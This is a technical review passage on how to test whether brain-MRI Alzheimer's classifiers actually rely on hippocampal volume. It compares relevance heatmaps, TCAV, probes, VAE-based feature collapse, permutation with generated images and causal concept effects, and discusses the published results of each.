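In *Improving 3D convolutional neural network comprehensibility via interactive visualization of relevance maps*, Dyrba, Hanzig and colleagues (2021) compared a heatmap with measured volume. They trained a network on 663 people from ADNI: 254 healthy, 220 with mild cognitive impairment and 189 with Alzheimer's dementia. They combined the two patient groups into a single "disease" class. They then tested the network on 1,655 people from three other samples.

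The network received preprocessed scans. Software extracted the grey matter and registered it nonlinearly to a template. It then rescaled each voxel to compensate for the stretching, so that the voxel's value reflected how much grey matter the person had there. This preserves volume differences that the registration would otherwise weaken. A further step removed the effects of age, sex, head size and magnet strength, as estimated from the healthy people.

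The researchers used relevance propagation to make a map for each person, then summed the relevance inside a standard outline of the hippocampus. Among 474 people from the German study DELCODE, the correlation between this sum and hippocampal volume was −0.87, meaning that people with smaller hippocampi tended to have more relevance there.

Part of this correlation would arise even if the network used some other region. The relevance in the whole map adds up to the network's score, which is higher for patients, and patients have smaller hippocampi. Hippocampal volume had a correlation of −0.62 with whole-brain relevance. Its correlation with relevance inside the hippocampus was stronger, which suggests that the map is at least partly specific to that region.

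The relevance formula may explain some of the rest of the correlation. A voxel's relevance depends on its own value as well as on the network's weights, and Dyrba and colleagues measured hippocampal volume from the same grey-matter maps, using the same outline. A correlation also doesn't depend on the overall size of the quantities it compares. If the network gave the hippocampus only a little weight, the relevance there would be small but could still follow the volume closely.

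The correlation also varied between the ten networks trained in cross-validation, from −0.44 to −0.88, with a median of −0.84. Yet all ten distinguished dementia patients from healthy people in DELCODE about equally well (mean AUC 0.938, standard deviation 0.013). Networks with stronger correlations tended to be better at recognising mild cognitive impairment, but with only ten networks this could be chance (p = 0.059).

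Dyrba and colleagues also compared the network with hippocampal volume as a classifier, after correcting the volume for age, sex, head size and magnet strength. The AUCs for distinguishing each patient group from healthy people were:

| Sample | Dementia, volume | Dementia, network | Mild impairment, volume | Mild impairment, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADNI-3 | 0.917 | 0.913 | 0.683 | 0.684 |
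| AIBL (Australia) | 0.927 | 0.950 | 0.741 | 0.763 |
| DELCODE | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.774 | 0.775 |

The researchers concluded that the network had limited value over the traditional measurement. As with the other classifiers, similar performance doesn't show that the network used the volume. Checking whether the network and the volume misclassified the same people would be more informative.

In one of the paper's tests, the researchers changed the input for a healthy person with an average hippocampal volume, to whom the network had given a 20% probability of disease. They halved the grey-matter values inside a cube with 30 mm edges, moved the cube across the brain and recorded the new probability at each position. The areas where this changed the probability matched the bright areas of the heatmaps.

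Unlike the correlation, this result is evidence of an effect on the output, but it comes from one person. The cube is also 27 cubic centimetres, about nine times the volume of a hippocampus, so the test can't isolate the hippocampus from its surroundings.

The same test gives reason to doubt that the network uses volume itself. Total relevance was highest when the side of the cube just touched the important regions, so the highest values formed a ring around them. The researchers inferred that the network was probably more sensitive to thinning of the grey matter than to an evenly spread loss. The network may also have responded to the artificial edge of the cube. In either case, a heatmap could highlight the hippocampus even if the network did not respond to volume itself.

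### Testing heatmaps against a known answer

Nobody knows in advance what an Alzheimer's classifier uses, so a surprising heatmap may come from a faulty method or from a network that uses unexpected parts of the scan. Siegel and colleagues avoided this problem by training networks on tasks whose answers depend on a known region. They used about 45,000 scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and tested the heatmaps on unaltered scans.

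A network can estimate ordinary hippocampal volume from the ventricles, so before using the volume as a target, the researchers removed the part that other brain measurements predict. They first summarised those measurements as principal components, which capture variation that many regions share, such as overall brain size. They then fitted a formula that predicts hippocampal volume from the components, and subtracted the predicted volume from the actual one. This corrected volume measures how much larger or smaller a person's hippocampus is than expected from the rest of their brain.

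They made ten such targets, including volumes, tissue brightness, cortical thickness and surface area. To check that each target depended on its region, they trained one network on full scans and another on scans with the region blanked out. They measured success by R², the share of the variation in the target that the predictions explain. For the corrected volume of the left hippocampus, R² was 0.72 with full scans and 0.04 with the region blanked out. For the caudate, another deep structure, it fell from 0.88 to 0.03, and for seven of the other targets it fell to 0.00. For the brain stem, it fell only from 0.77 to 0.31.

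The skull-stripping experiments did not produce such large drops, so here the network trained on full scans must have used the region. The region's size is slightly unclear, because the blanked area included a margin that the main text gives as 20 mm and an appendix as 2 mm. A 20 mm margin would include a good deal of tissue and fluid around the hippocampus.

Siegel and colleagues then scored the heatmaps in two ways. The true positive rate is the share of scans in which the correct region was among the three brightest regions. The false positive rate is the share in which the map was very bright more than 2 cm away from the correct region. The table gives some of their results, with the range over four versions of relevance propagation:

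| Target | GradCAM, true positives | SmoothGrad, true positives | LRP, false positives | SmoothGrad, false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hippocampal volume | 6% | 99% | 41–72% | 0% |
| Caudate volume | 84% | 100% | 29–59% | 0% |
| Putamen brightness | 0% | 99% | 26–48% | 1% |
| Thickness of the short insular gyrus | 0% | 99% | 86–99% | 4% |
| Thickness of the postcentral gyrus | 14% | 100% | 63–86% | 22% |

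Standard GradCAM, which uses the network's last convolutional layer, almost never placed the hippocampus among the top three regions, although it often placed the caudate there. With an earlier layer, the hippocampus was in the top three 65% of the time, but the caudate only 8%. Someone who doesn't already know which regions the network uses can't tell which layer to choose.

Relevance propagation often highlighted regions that should not have mattered. The version with the 72% error rate for the hippocampus counts only positive contributions in the convolutional layers and uses a slightly different rule in the last layer. Dyrba and colleagues used almost the same combination of rules. That error rate may not apply to their network, which was smaller and received grey-matter maps, but it still makes their heatmaps weaker evidence.

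The pattern held when Siegel and colleagues repeated the main analyses with a second network architecture. It also held for white-matter lesions and for "artificial diseases", such as a thick postcentral gyrus combined with a small hippocampus. On ordinary photographs, however, GradCAM and relevance propagation did well and SmoothGrad did worse. The researchers suggest that people have tuned the rules of relevance propagation to outline objects in photographs. In a brain scan, such rules would favour strong edges, like those of the ventricles and the brain stem. This is another reason for caution about the skull-stripping heatmaps, which were brightest at the edge of the brain.

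The researchers partly acknowledge a weakness in the case against relevance propagation. A network has to compare the hippocampus with the rest of the brain to work out the *corrected* hippocampal volume. For example, if hippocampal and ventricular volume have a correlation of −0.6, the corrected target is the hippocampal volume plus 0.6 times the ventricular volume, with both in standard units. Hippocampal volume alone explains 64% of the variation in this target, ventricular volume alone explains none, and the two together explain all of it.

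A good network would therefore use both the hippocampus and the ventricles, and a faithful heatmap would highlight both. Blanking the hippocampus would still reduce R² to zero, because the ventricles are useless on their own. Some of the "false" positives may thus be correct, and SmoothGrad may have missed regions that the network used for comparison. Siegel and colleagues reply that medical heatmaps should emphasise the regions directly related to the target. That is a reasonable preference, but it is more about what readers want from a heatmap than about what the network did. Even if some of the false positives are correct, GradCAM often missed the one region that the network must have used.

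SmoothGrad has a good record of finding the right region, but its heatmaps don't show which property of that region the network uses. It correctly highlighted the caudate when the target was the caudate's volume, and the putamen when the target was the putamen's brightness. The researchers knew which property the network used because they had chosen the target. An Alzheimer's classifier is given only the diagnosis as its target, so the property it uses remains unknown.

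### Two accounts of one network

Siegel and colleagues also show how much the choice of method can matter. They trained a network to predict age from brain scans and applied it to 142 people with multiple sclerosis and to matched healthy people. Such networks tend to overestimate patients' ages, and the researchers wanted to know which parts of the brain led to the overestimates.

The area around the ventricles contributed more to the predicted age in patients than in healthy people according to relevance propagation, GradCAM and a third method, but less according to SmoothGrad and two other methods. Retraining the network from different starting weights did not remove the disagreement.

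The researchers call the two accounts mutually exclusive, which may be slightly too strong because the methods compute different quantities. If the predicted age rises with ventricular size and then levels off, very wide ventricles contribute a lot to the prediction, but a small further change in their size has no effect. However, DeepLift, one of the methods that agreed with SmoothGrad, compares each scan with a reference image and should detect such a contribution, so this probably doesn't fully explain the conflict.

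Judging the maps by plausibility would have favored the first account, because multiple sclerosis is known to enlarge the ventricles. Yet that account came from the methods that did badly when the answer was known. The same problem affects comparisons with the medical literature. Siegel and colleagues cite work by Wang, Honnorat and colleagues (2023), who found that heatmaps of Alzheimer's classifiers captured the pattern of damage reported in a large meta-analysis. Such agreement shows that the maps are bright where the disease usually causes damage. But a method that tends to highlight unusual tissue could produce the full pattern even if the network used only some of those areas.

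### Concept vectors and the coloured bars

Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) examines properties directly. The researcher collects images that have some property, such as stripes, and images that don't. The researcher then runs both sets through the network and records the values in one of its internal layers. A simple classifier finds the direction in the space of these values that best separates the two sets. This direction is the concept vector.

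TCAV then takes images of one class, such as zebras, and calculates for each whether a small step along the vector would raise the network's "zebra" score. The TCAV score is the share of images for which it would. A TCAV score near 1 is supposed to mean that the property consistently pushes the network towards the class.

For hippocampal volume, the two sets could be scans with small and with large hippocampi. But scans with small hippocampi would also tend to show wide ventricles and a thin cortex. The concept vector would probably combine all three, so a high score might be due to any of them.

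In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) tested TCAV on images simple enough to edit perfectly. Each image contained one red or green bar, which the network had to classify as horizontal or vertical. In the training data, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green, so colour was a good but imperfect cue.

The researchers then changed only the colour of each test bar. The network's predictions stayed the same, so it was not using colour. TCAV nevertheless gave colour the highest possible score, 1.0. Goyal and colleagues think the correlation between colour and class probably caused the high score.

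They repeated the experiment with other proportions. The "effect" below is the average change in output when only the colour changes. The "difference" is the gap between the average outputs for red and for green bars, without any editing:

| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | Effect of colour | Difference in output | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
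| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |

The correlation between colour and orientation explains the difference of 0.21 in the first row. If the two classes are equally common, 60% of the red bars and 40% of the green bars are horizontal. A network that classifies every bar correctly will answer "horizontal" at those same rates, a difference of 0.20, even if it does not use colour. Similarly, the disease score of any accurate Alzheimer's classifier will correlate with hippocampal volume, because the diagnosis does.

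TCAV scores and effects are on different scales, so a score of 0.96 for an effect of 0.39 isn't quite an overestimate. A TCAV score is the share of images for which the network's output would rise, however slightly. TCAV should at least distinguish a property that the network uses from one that it ignores, but it gave colour the maximum score both for the network that ignored colour and for one whose output changed by 0.58 when colour changed.

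The bars are an easy case in one respect, because orientation determines the class completely and a network that has learned it gains nothing from colour. No single cue determines an Alzheimer's diagnosis, so a network can usually gain a little by adding another one.

In another experiment, closer to this situation, Goyal and colleagues pasted an object into photographs of bathrooms and showers, two classes that are easy to confuse. The object appeared in 60% of the bathrooms and 40% of the showers, and adding or removing it changed the output by 0.13 on average. When the classes were easy to distinguish, networks learned to ignore the object. So a network is more likely to use hippocampal volume than the bars alone would suggest, but measuring how much still requires a test.

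### Information that a network contains but does not use

An internal probe is a simple formula, often a weighted sum, that predicts a feature from the values in one of a network's layers. Researchers record these values for many scans, fit the formula on some and test it on the others. If it predicts hippocampal volume well, the volume is *decodable* from that layer.

A probe may succeed because the feature correlates with something else the network measures, as with the network that responds only to the ventricles. But a feature can be decodable and unused even without such a correlation. Suppose a layer contains two values, *u* for ventricular volume and *v* for hippocampal volume, and the final score is 2*u* + 0*v*. A probe could read the hippocampal volume perfectly from *v*, but changing *v* would not affect the score, because the next step multiplies *v* by zero.

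A probe can probably recover hippocampal volume from the early layers of any network, because the first layer's values are a lightly processed copy of the scan. Success in a late layer is stronger evidence that the network uses the volume, because later layers have discarded more information. But the volume may still be there unused, since training penalises wrong diagnoses and does not generally penalise keeping harmless information.

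A failed probe is not conclusive either, because a weighted sum can miss information in a more complicated form. For instance, a network might represent hippocampal volume as the product of two values, neither of which follows the volume on its own.

To test whether the network uses what a probe has found, one could change the internal values along the probe's direction and see whether the score changes. Like TCAV, this requires access to the network's internals. Correlated features are a problem here too, because the direction for a small hippocampus may partly be a direction for wide ventricles.

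## Removing the feature from every test image and measuring the loss of accuracy

Editing the scans requires no access to the network's internals. In *Measuring Feature Dependency of Neural Networks by Collapsing Feature Dimensions*, Jin, Dwyer and Fletcher edit every scan in a test set so that all have the same hippocampal volume. They then run the trained network on the edited scans and compare its accuracy with its accuracy on the originals. They call the edit a *feature collapse* and the new score *accuracy after collapse*.

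If every scan is edited to have the same volume, volume can no longer help distinguish who is ill. A network that used only volume would then give every scan the same score and label, so its balanced accuracy would be 0.5. A network that did not use volume would be as accurate as before, provided the edit changed nothing else.

A network that uses several cues should end up in between. By the earlier bell-curve calculation, a network that combined volume with an equally good, independent cue would be about 87% accurate, and about 79% accurate without the volume. Its accuracy could fall further if its cutoff no longer suited the edited scans, though an unsuitable cutoff doesn't affect AUC.

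### Removing a weighted sum

The simplest features are weighted sums of the voxel values. If *v* is the list of weights, scaled so that their squares add up to 1, the feature is *f*(*x*) = *x*·*v*: multiply each voxel by its weight and add up the results. To remove the feature, one subtracts the right multiple of *v* from the image:

*x*′ = *x* − (*x*·*v*)*v*

If an image has only two voxels, *x* = (2, 1), and the weights are *v* = (0.6, 0.8), the feature value is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Subtracting 2*v* = (1.2, 1.6) gives *x*′ = (0.8, −0.6), whose feature value is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. The same formula gives every other image a feature value of 0.

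The edit preserves any feature whose direction is at right angles to *v*. Here, the weighted sum with weights (0.8, −0.6) is such a feature, and it equals 1 both before and after the edit. The brightness of the first voxel drops from 2 to 0.8 because its direction is not at right angles to *v*. So even in this simple case, removing one feature also changes other features that overlap with it.

Setting hippocampal volume to zero would be strange, since no real scan shows a hippocampus with zero volume. Subtracting (*x*·*v* − *b*)*v* instead sets the feature to any chosen baseline *b* in every image. With *b* = 1, the example becomes (1.4, 0.2). The researchers used the feature's mean over the dataset as the baseline.

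### Following the gradient

Many features, such as the aspect ratio of a shape, are not weighted sums, so no single direction *v* works for every image. One can still ask which small change to a particular image would raise the feature fastest. The answer is the feature's gradient, ∇*f*, which lists how fast the feature changes as each voxel gets brighter. The edit then becomes a path that follows the gradient, with the direction recomputed along the way:

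d*c*/d*t* = ∇*f*(*c*(*t*)), starting from *c*(0) = *x*

Here *c*(*t*) is the image after following the path for a time *t*. We follow the path forwards if the feature starts below the baseline and backwards if it starts above, stopping where *f*(*c*(*t*)) = *b*. If the feature is a weighted sum, its gradient is *v* everywhere, so the path is a straight line and the result is the same as before.

Nothing in this equation keeps the image realistic. The researchers illustrate the problem with white ellipses on a black background. The feature is the aspect ratio, which they calculate from how widely the white pixels spread along the ellipse's long and short axes. Making a long horizontal ellipse rounder means lowering this ratio. Pixels far from the centre affect the spread most, so the fastest way to lower the ratio is to brighten the black background far above and below the ellipse and darken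 its left and right tips.

The calculated aspect ratio soon reaches its target, but the picture now shows a dimmed ellipse with a haze around it instead of a rounder ellipse. This picture is off the data manifold, and a classifier trained on clean ellipses might give any answer to it. A loss of accuracy would therefore no longer show that the classifier depended on the aspect ratio.

### The same path in latent space

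To keep the edited images realistic, Jin, Dwyer and Fletcher first train a VAE on the images and then follow the gradient in its latent space. Write ψ for the encoder, φ for the decoder and *z* for a latent code. The feature value of a code is the feature value of the image it decodes to, *f*(φ(*z*)). The path now consists of codes instead of images:

d*c*/d*t* = *D*φ(*c*(*t*))ᵀ ∇*f*(φ(*c*(*t*))), starting from *c*(0) = ψ(*x*)

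*D*φ is a table of how fast each voxel changes with each number in the code. Multiplying it by ∇*f*, the effect of each voxel on the feature, gives the effect of each number in the code on the feature. Software can compute this product without writing out the table, using the same kind of backward calculation as in training.

A two-pixel example shows how the decoder keeps the image realistic. Suppose that in all realistic images, the second pixel's brightness is the square of the first's, so the decoder is φ(*z*) = (*z*, *z*²). The feature is the second pixel's brightness, and its baseline is 1. Removing the feature from the image (2, 4) therefore means lowering the second pixel from 4 to 1. Following the gradient in pixel space changes only that pixel and gives (2, 1), which is unrealistic because 1 is not the square of 2. Following it in latent space lowers *z* from 2 to 1, which changes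 both pixels and gives the realistic image (1, 1).

The computer follows the path in small steps. The algorithm for one scan is:

1. Encode the scan as *z* = ψ(*x*) and decode it again as *x*′ = φ(*z*).
2. Set *s* to +1 if *f*(*x*′) is above the baseline *b*, and to −1 if it is below.
3. Repeat steps 4 to 6 for as long as *f*(*x*′) is still on the side of the baseline where it started.
4. Compute *u* = *D*φ(*z*)ᵀ ∇*f*(*x*′), the direction in latent space that raises the feature fastest.
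5. Replace *z* with *z* − *s*α*u*, where α is a small number that sets the step size.
6. Decode the new code as *x*′ = φ(*z*).
7. Return *x*′.

In the two-pixel example, *u* is 2*z*. With α = 0.1, the code goes from 2 to 1.6, 1.28, 1.02 and 0.82, and the feature from 4 to 2.56, 1.64, 1.05 and 0.67. The algorithm stops at 0.67 because that is below the baseline, overshooting it by a third. With α = 0.001, it would overshoot by less than half a percent.

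### What the tester needs

The classifier does not appear anywhere in this algorithm. The gradients come from the feature and the decoder, both of which the tester supplies.

The feature therefore has to be a formula with a useful gradient. A smooth count of bright voxels would work, with each voxel's contribution rising gradually from 0 to 1 around a brightness threshold. Simply counting the voxels above the threshold would not work, because making a voxel slightly brighter usually leaves the count unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. FreeSurfer has no useful gradient either. One could train a network to imitate it, but the edit might then change that network's estimate through its errors instead of changing the volume. The paper does not give its formula for volume. The researchers list the need for feature gradients and the large number of images needed to train the VAE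 as limitations of the method.

An earlier method from the same research group needed the classifier's gradients as well. In *Feature Gradient Flow for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Jin, Garneau and Fletcher (2023) measured how closely a classifier's gradient lines up with a feature's, on a scale from 0 (at right angles) to 1 (along the same line). Their network predicted from CT scans whether head and neck tumours would spread to distant parts of the body. The score was 0.038 for the tumour's extent, 0.013 for its aspect ratio, 0.0008 for overall brightness and 0.0000036 for a random feature.

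These numbers are hard to interpret. A score of 0.038 is close to zero, yet it is about ten thousand times the score of the random feature. The random feature scores so low because the images had 512 × 512 pixels, and a random direction in a space with that many dimensions has an expected score of 1/262,144, or 0.0000038, against any fixed direction. Almost any feature that varies smoothly across the image would probably score higher. The 2024 paper mentions that such scores are difficult to relate to a feature's importance, and a loss of accuracy is much easier to understand.

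### Ellipses with a known answer

The researchers first tried feature collapse on 10,000 images of ellipses that varied in horizontal and vertical position, size, rotation and aspect ratio. They divided the ellipses into two classes by aspect ratio alone. Any network that does better than chance must therefore use the aspect ratio, so the researchers knew in advance which feature the test should identify.

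They included two controls. Every edited image comes out of the decoder, and the network might do badly on decoded images even if no feature has changed. So the researchers also encoded and decoded the test images without editing them. For the other control, they collapsed ten random linear features, which are weighted sums of all the pixels with random weights. These have no particular meaning, so the resulting loss of accuracy indicates how much harm the editing does by itself. The accuracies, averaged over five-fold cross-validation, were:

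| Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.872 |
| Encoded and decoded only | 0.854 |
| Same size | 0.812 |
| Same value of a random linear feature | 0.786 |
| Same horizontal position | 0.770 |
| Same vertical position | 0.750 |
| Same aspect ratio | 0.494 |

The network's accuracy fell to chance once all the ellipses had the same aspect ratio. An edit that ruined the images would have the same effect, but the network still did fairly well after the other edits, so the editing process does not generally ruin the images.

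The other rows give less reason to trust the method on small effects. Position and size are unrelated to the class, so removing them perfectly should have reduced accuracy little or not at all. Compared with the decoded images, accuracy fell by 4 points when size was removed and by 10 when vertical position was removed. The researchers regard these losses as similar to or smaller than the loss for random features, and conclude that the network does not depend on position or size. But accuracy was lower after removing vertical position than after removing random features, by nearly twice the typical variation between folds.

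The network may have responded to position even though position was useless for the task, or the edit may have slightly changed the aspect ratio while moving the ellipse. Even the random features probably have some effect of this kind, since a random weighted sum of pixels depends a little on the ellipse's position and shape. Whatever the cause, removing a feature that carries no information about the class can lower accuracy by 10 points in this test.

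### The hippocampus

For the main experiment, Jin, Dwyer and Fletcher used the cropped and masked OASIS-3 images described earlier, in which everything outside the hippocampi is black. They again used five-fold cross-validation, so the results are averages over five trained networks.

They report balanced accuracy because the classes are unequal. *Combining imaging and shape features for prediction tasks of Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) describes OASIS-3 as containing 716 people with normal cognitive function and 318 with some cognitive decline. If the 925 subjects in the experiment were a similar mixture, their mean hippocampal volume was closer to the healthy average than to the patients'. A network that used only volume would then probably label every edited scan healthy.

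The edit was precise, reducing the standard deviation of the volumes to less than 2% of its original value. The researchers also tried a conditional VAE, which takes the desired volume as an additional input, but the volumes in its images were less tightly grouped around the target.

Balanced accuracy was 0.821 on the original images and 0.816 on images that had only gone through the encoder and decoder. The VAE's imperfections therefore cost the networks very little. The next table gives the results after each collapse, along with those from a further experiment in which the researchers followed the feature's gradient directly in the image, without the VAE:

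| Feature made equal | Edited in latent space | Edited voxel by voxel |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 0.530 | 0.772 |
| Aspect ratio | 0.798 | 0.814 |
| Average brightness | 0.806 | 0.819 |
| Random linear features | 0.816 | not reported |

Equalising the volume in latent space lowered accuracy by 28.6 points. The networks had been 31.6 points above chance on the decoded images, so they lost about nine tenths of that advantage. Some of the remaining 3 points may be real, but the variation between folds was 2.7 points. The loss was nearly three times the largest loss caused by removing an irrelevant feature in the ellipse test.

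The losses for aspect ratio (1.8 points) and average brightness (1.0) are smaller than the variation between folds, but the networks may still have used these features. All the edits used the same five networks, so the loss from each edit could be consistent across folds even if the networks differed in overall accuracy. The paper gives only the averages and the overall variation, not the loss within each fold.

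Removing the random features didn't reduce accuracy here, whereas it reduced accuracy by 7 points in the ellipse test. Making volumes equal visibly enlarges some hippocampi and shrinks others, while making a random weighted sum equal may barely change the image. The paper doesn't report how much each edit changed the images. If the random edits were much smaller, they are a weak control for the volume edit, because they don't show how much accuracy the networks would lose from a large but irrelevant change.

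### Why the voxel-by-voxel edit had less effect

When the researchers edited the voxels directly, the volume again reached its target, but the networks' accuracy fell only about 5 points from 0.821. Someone who ran only this test would have concluded that volume mattered moderately. The results also varied more between folds, with a standard deviation of 0.043 compared with 0.027 for edits in latent space. The researchers suggest that the edited images may have left the data manifold, which would make the networks' behaviour less predictable.

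A more specific reason is probably that an edit can equalise the *calculated* volume without removing the visible difference in size. Suppose the volume feature is the total brightness of a masked image with 20,000 voxels. One person's hippocampi fill 2,000 voxels and another's fill 3,000, all with a brightness of 1, and the edit brings both totals to the baseline of 2,500. Every voxel has the same effect on the total, so following the gradient changes them all equally. Each voxel becomes 0.025 brighter in the first image and 0.025 darker in the second.

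Both totals are now exactly 2,500, but anyone can still see which hippocampi are larger. A network that responds to where the tissue ends would also still tell the two people apart. The second image has a background darker than black, which no training image had.

If the VAE has learned the data well, no latent code decodes to an image with an evenly grey background, so an edit in latent space can't raise the total by greying the background. It has to move towards codes for larger or brighter hippocampi instead. So *f*(*x*′) = *b* for every image is necessary for removing a feature but does not guarantee that the information is gone.

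Another possible explanation for the gap between 0.772 and 0.530 is that edits in latent space change other features of the hippocampus along with its volume. The two explanations could both be true, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributes.

### Cell nuclei

The third experiment used microscope images of colon tissue from the Lizard dataset. The researchers cropped the images around individual cell nuclei, 2,000 for each of six types, and trained networks to identify the type. Accuracy was 0.606 on the original images and 0.581 on decoded images, while guessing at random would give 0.167. Making all nuclei the same size reduced accuracy to 0.449. Doing the same for colour saturation reduced it to 0.468, for hue to 0.482, and for aspect ratio to 0.519. Equalising random features reduced it to 0.524.

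The researchers conclude that the networks used size, saturation and hue. Collapsing any single feature did not bring accuracy near chance, as expected when a classifier uses several cues. However, the evidence for hue is weaker than the paper suggests. Its result was 4.2 points below that of the random features, but in the ellipse test even vertical position, which was irrelevant, was 3.6 points below. The conclusion about size is safer because its result was 7.5 points below.

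### How far the hippocampus result extends

The networks in the main experiment received only the hippocampi, so their strong dependence on volume is not very surprising. A network that received the whole head could get most of its accuracy from other cues, and we can't tell from these results how much equalising hippocampal volume would affect it.

The result also depends on one way of measuring the hippocampus. FreeSurfer's labels determined which voxels the mask kept, so the volume that the networks could respond to was the amount of tissue FreeSurfer had labelled. That volume would reflect FreeSurfer's errors, which differ between patients and healthy people.

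The paper shows that volume was nearly constant after the collapse, but it has no table of how aspect ratio, brightness or other features changed with it. The sample images look realistic, but that doesn't show that only the volume changed. If small hippocampi in the dataset also tend to have a particular shape, the edit may have altered that shape too. The separate aspect ratio and brightness tests make it unlikely that either feature alone caused the loss of accuracy, but they don't cover every other feature of shape.

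The researchers write that their measure confirms volume as an "essential feature for the classifier to learn". This goes beyond their experiment, in which they tested networks after training and found that they depended on volume, or on volume together with whatever changed alongside it. Another network might learn to do the task without it. Testing this would require equalising the volume in the *training* scans as well and training a new network on them. If that network reached a balanced accuracy of, say, 0.75, volume would not be essential for the task.

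### Shuffling instead of equalising

No other research group appears to have repeated the hippocampus experiment, but Jabbour, Kondas and colleagues (2024), in *DEPICT*, tested a similar idea on other images. They shuffled a feature's values among the images instead of giving every image the same value. This technique, called permutation importance, has long been used on tables of data. Shuffling the "age" column, for example, gives each person somebody else's age, which makes a program that relies on age less accurate. Shuffling breaks the connection between the feature and the label but keeps a natural range of values, so researchers don't need to choose a baseline.

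To do this with images, Jabbour and colleagues wrote a caption for each one listing its features, and trained a diffusion model to generate images from the captions. A diffusion model turns random noise into an image in many small steps, guided here by the caption. The researchers generated one test set from the original captions and others after shuffling one feature across the captions. The fall in the classifier's AUC from the first set to one of the others measures how much the classifier relies on the feature shuffled in that set. Unlike an edited scan, a generated image may differ from the original in many respects.

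The researchers first tested the method on pictures of coloured shapes, using 100 classifiers whose reliance on each shape they knew exactly. The shuffling scores correlated with the true values at 0.92, while scores based on GradCAM heatmaps correlated at 0.08. The method did less well with photographs. For six classifiers of everyday scenes, which could draw on any of 15 kinds of object, the correlation was 0.35, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.66. Judged by the classifiers' performance on them, the generated photographs were realistic enough for only three of the six.

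In a medical test, they trained three networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays, and deliberately selected the training data so that pneumonia coincided perfectly with one characteristic of the patient. On generated X-rays, shuffling had these effects:

| Characteristic | AUC before shuffling | AUC after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Body mass index above 30 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| Age above 60 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
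| Sex | 1.00 | 0.53 |

The test correctly detected the reliance in all three networks. The AUC of 0.70 for body mass index is harder to interpret, because that network may also have used other cues, or the generated X-rays may not have fully reflected the shuffled value. The captions included the radiologist's report, which could still mention a characteristic the researchers had shuffled elsewhere in the caption.

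Jabbour and colleagues also checked whether shuffling had changed other features, a check the hippocampus paper did not report. They used a separate network to recognise each feature before and after shuffling. On the X-rays, its performance changed somewhat for lung opacity and lung lesions, which they had not shuffled. They therefore advise caution about attributing the whole fall in AUC to body mass index, age or sex.

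### Explaining the variance of the output

Two of the researchers from the hippocampus study later proposed a different score. Jin, Zhu and Fletcher (2026), in *Feature Attribution for Deep Learning Models through Total Variance Decomposition*, measure how much of the variation in a network's output a feature explains. In symbols, with *Y* for the output and *F* for the feature, the score is

Var(E[*Y* | *F*]) / Var(*Y*)

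The researchers group the images by feature value, average the network's outputs in each group, and divide the variance of these averages by the variance of all the outputs. The result lies between 0 and 1. With plenty of data, they can calculate it from the unedited test images. When data are scarce, they use a diffusion model to generate images with a given feature value. They tested the method on synthetic images with a known answer and on brain scans from OASIS-3.

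The score is easy to compare between features and doesn't depend on a cutoff or a baseline, but it measures something different from feature collapse. In the earlier example, the network responds only to the size of the ventricles. If its output rises in proportion to that size, and ventricular and hippocampal volume follow bell curves with a correlation of −0.6, then hippocampal volume explains 0.6², or 36%, of the variance in the output, even though the network doesn't use it. Generating images with a given hippocampal volume wouldn't change this, as long as the images preserved the correlation. Collapsing hippocampal volume without changing the ventricles would not affect the network's accuracy.

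## Setting the feature to a chosen value, or searching for the change that alters the diagnosis

Collapsing a feature shows how much of a network's accuracy depends on it, but not how far the disease score would move if a particular person's hippocampus were 10% smaller. To measure that change, a tester sets the hippocampal volume in the person's scan to a chosen value and runs the network again. A tester can also search for a change to the scan that turns a "healthy" result into "Alzheimer's". This search doesn't require naming a feature in advance, but its result depends heavily on which changes the tester allows.

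### The average effect of setting a feature

Goyal and colleagues, who ran the experiment with the coloured bars, call the average effect of setting a feature the *causal concept effect* (CaCE). For a feature *C* that is either present (1) or absent (0), it is

CaCE = E[*g*(*x*) | do(*C* = 1)] − E[*g*(*x*) | do(*C* = 0)]

*g*(*x*) is again the classifier's output, which the paper writes as *f*, and E is the average over images. The *do-operator* comes from Judea Pearl's work on causality. do(*C* = 1) means making the feature present in every image, whatever else the image shows. Without the "do", E[*g*(*x*) | *C* = 1] is the average over only the images that already had the feature.

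Let *C* = 1 stand for a small hippocampus. Any accurate network gives people who already have small hippocampi higher disease scores on average, whether or not it uses the hippocampus. The intervention do(*C* = 1) shrinks the hippocampus in everybody's scan, and do(*C* = 0) restores it. The effect is the average score under do(*C* = 1) minus the average score under do(*C* = 0), and both averages include the same people with the same ventricles. The effect is 0 if the network doesn't use the hippocampus, and it can be at most 1 if the output runs from 0 to 1.

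The definition assumes that one can change a single feature without changing any others, but Goyal and colleagues point out that this isn't always possible. If a hippocampus shrinks, something else has to fill the space. Fluid could fill it, which widens the temporal horn, or neighbouring tissue could move in. A network might respond to one of these changes and not the other, so a CaCE for hippocampal volume always refers to a particular way of shrinking the hippocampus.

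### Estimating the effect with a conditional autoencoder

Goyal and colleagues could recolour a bar in an image perfectly, but for most features they needed a generative model. They trained a conditional VAE on the classifier's training images. Its decoder takes the feature value, the class label and the latent code as inputs, so they could change the feature value without changing the label or the latent code.

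They used this model in two ways. To *sample* pairs, they drew a random latent code, decoded it once with the feature and once without, and subtracted the classifier's outputs. To *edit* real images, they encoded a test image, decoded the resulting code with the opposite feature value, and compared the classifier's outputs for the edited and original images. In both cases, they averaged over many images.

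In some datasets they also knew the true effect, because they could make the change directly. The percentages in this table show how often the feature (red for the bars, a pasted object for the photographs) appeared in each of the two classes:

| Images | Feature in each class | True effect | Sampled pairs | Edited images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Bars | 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
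| Bars | 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
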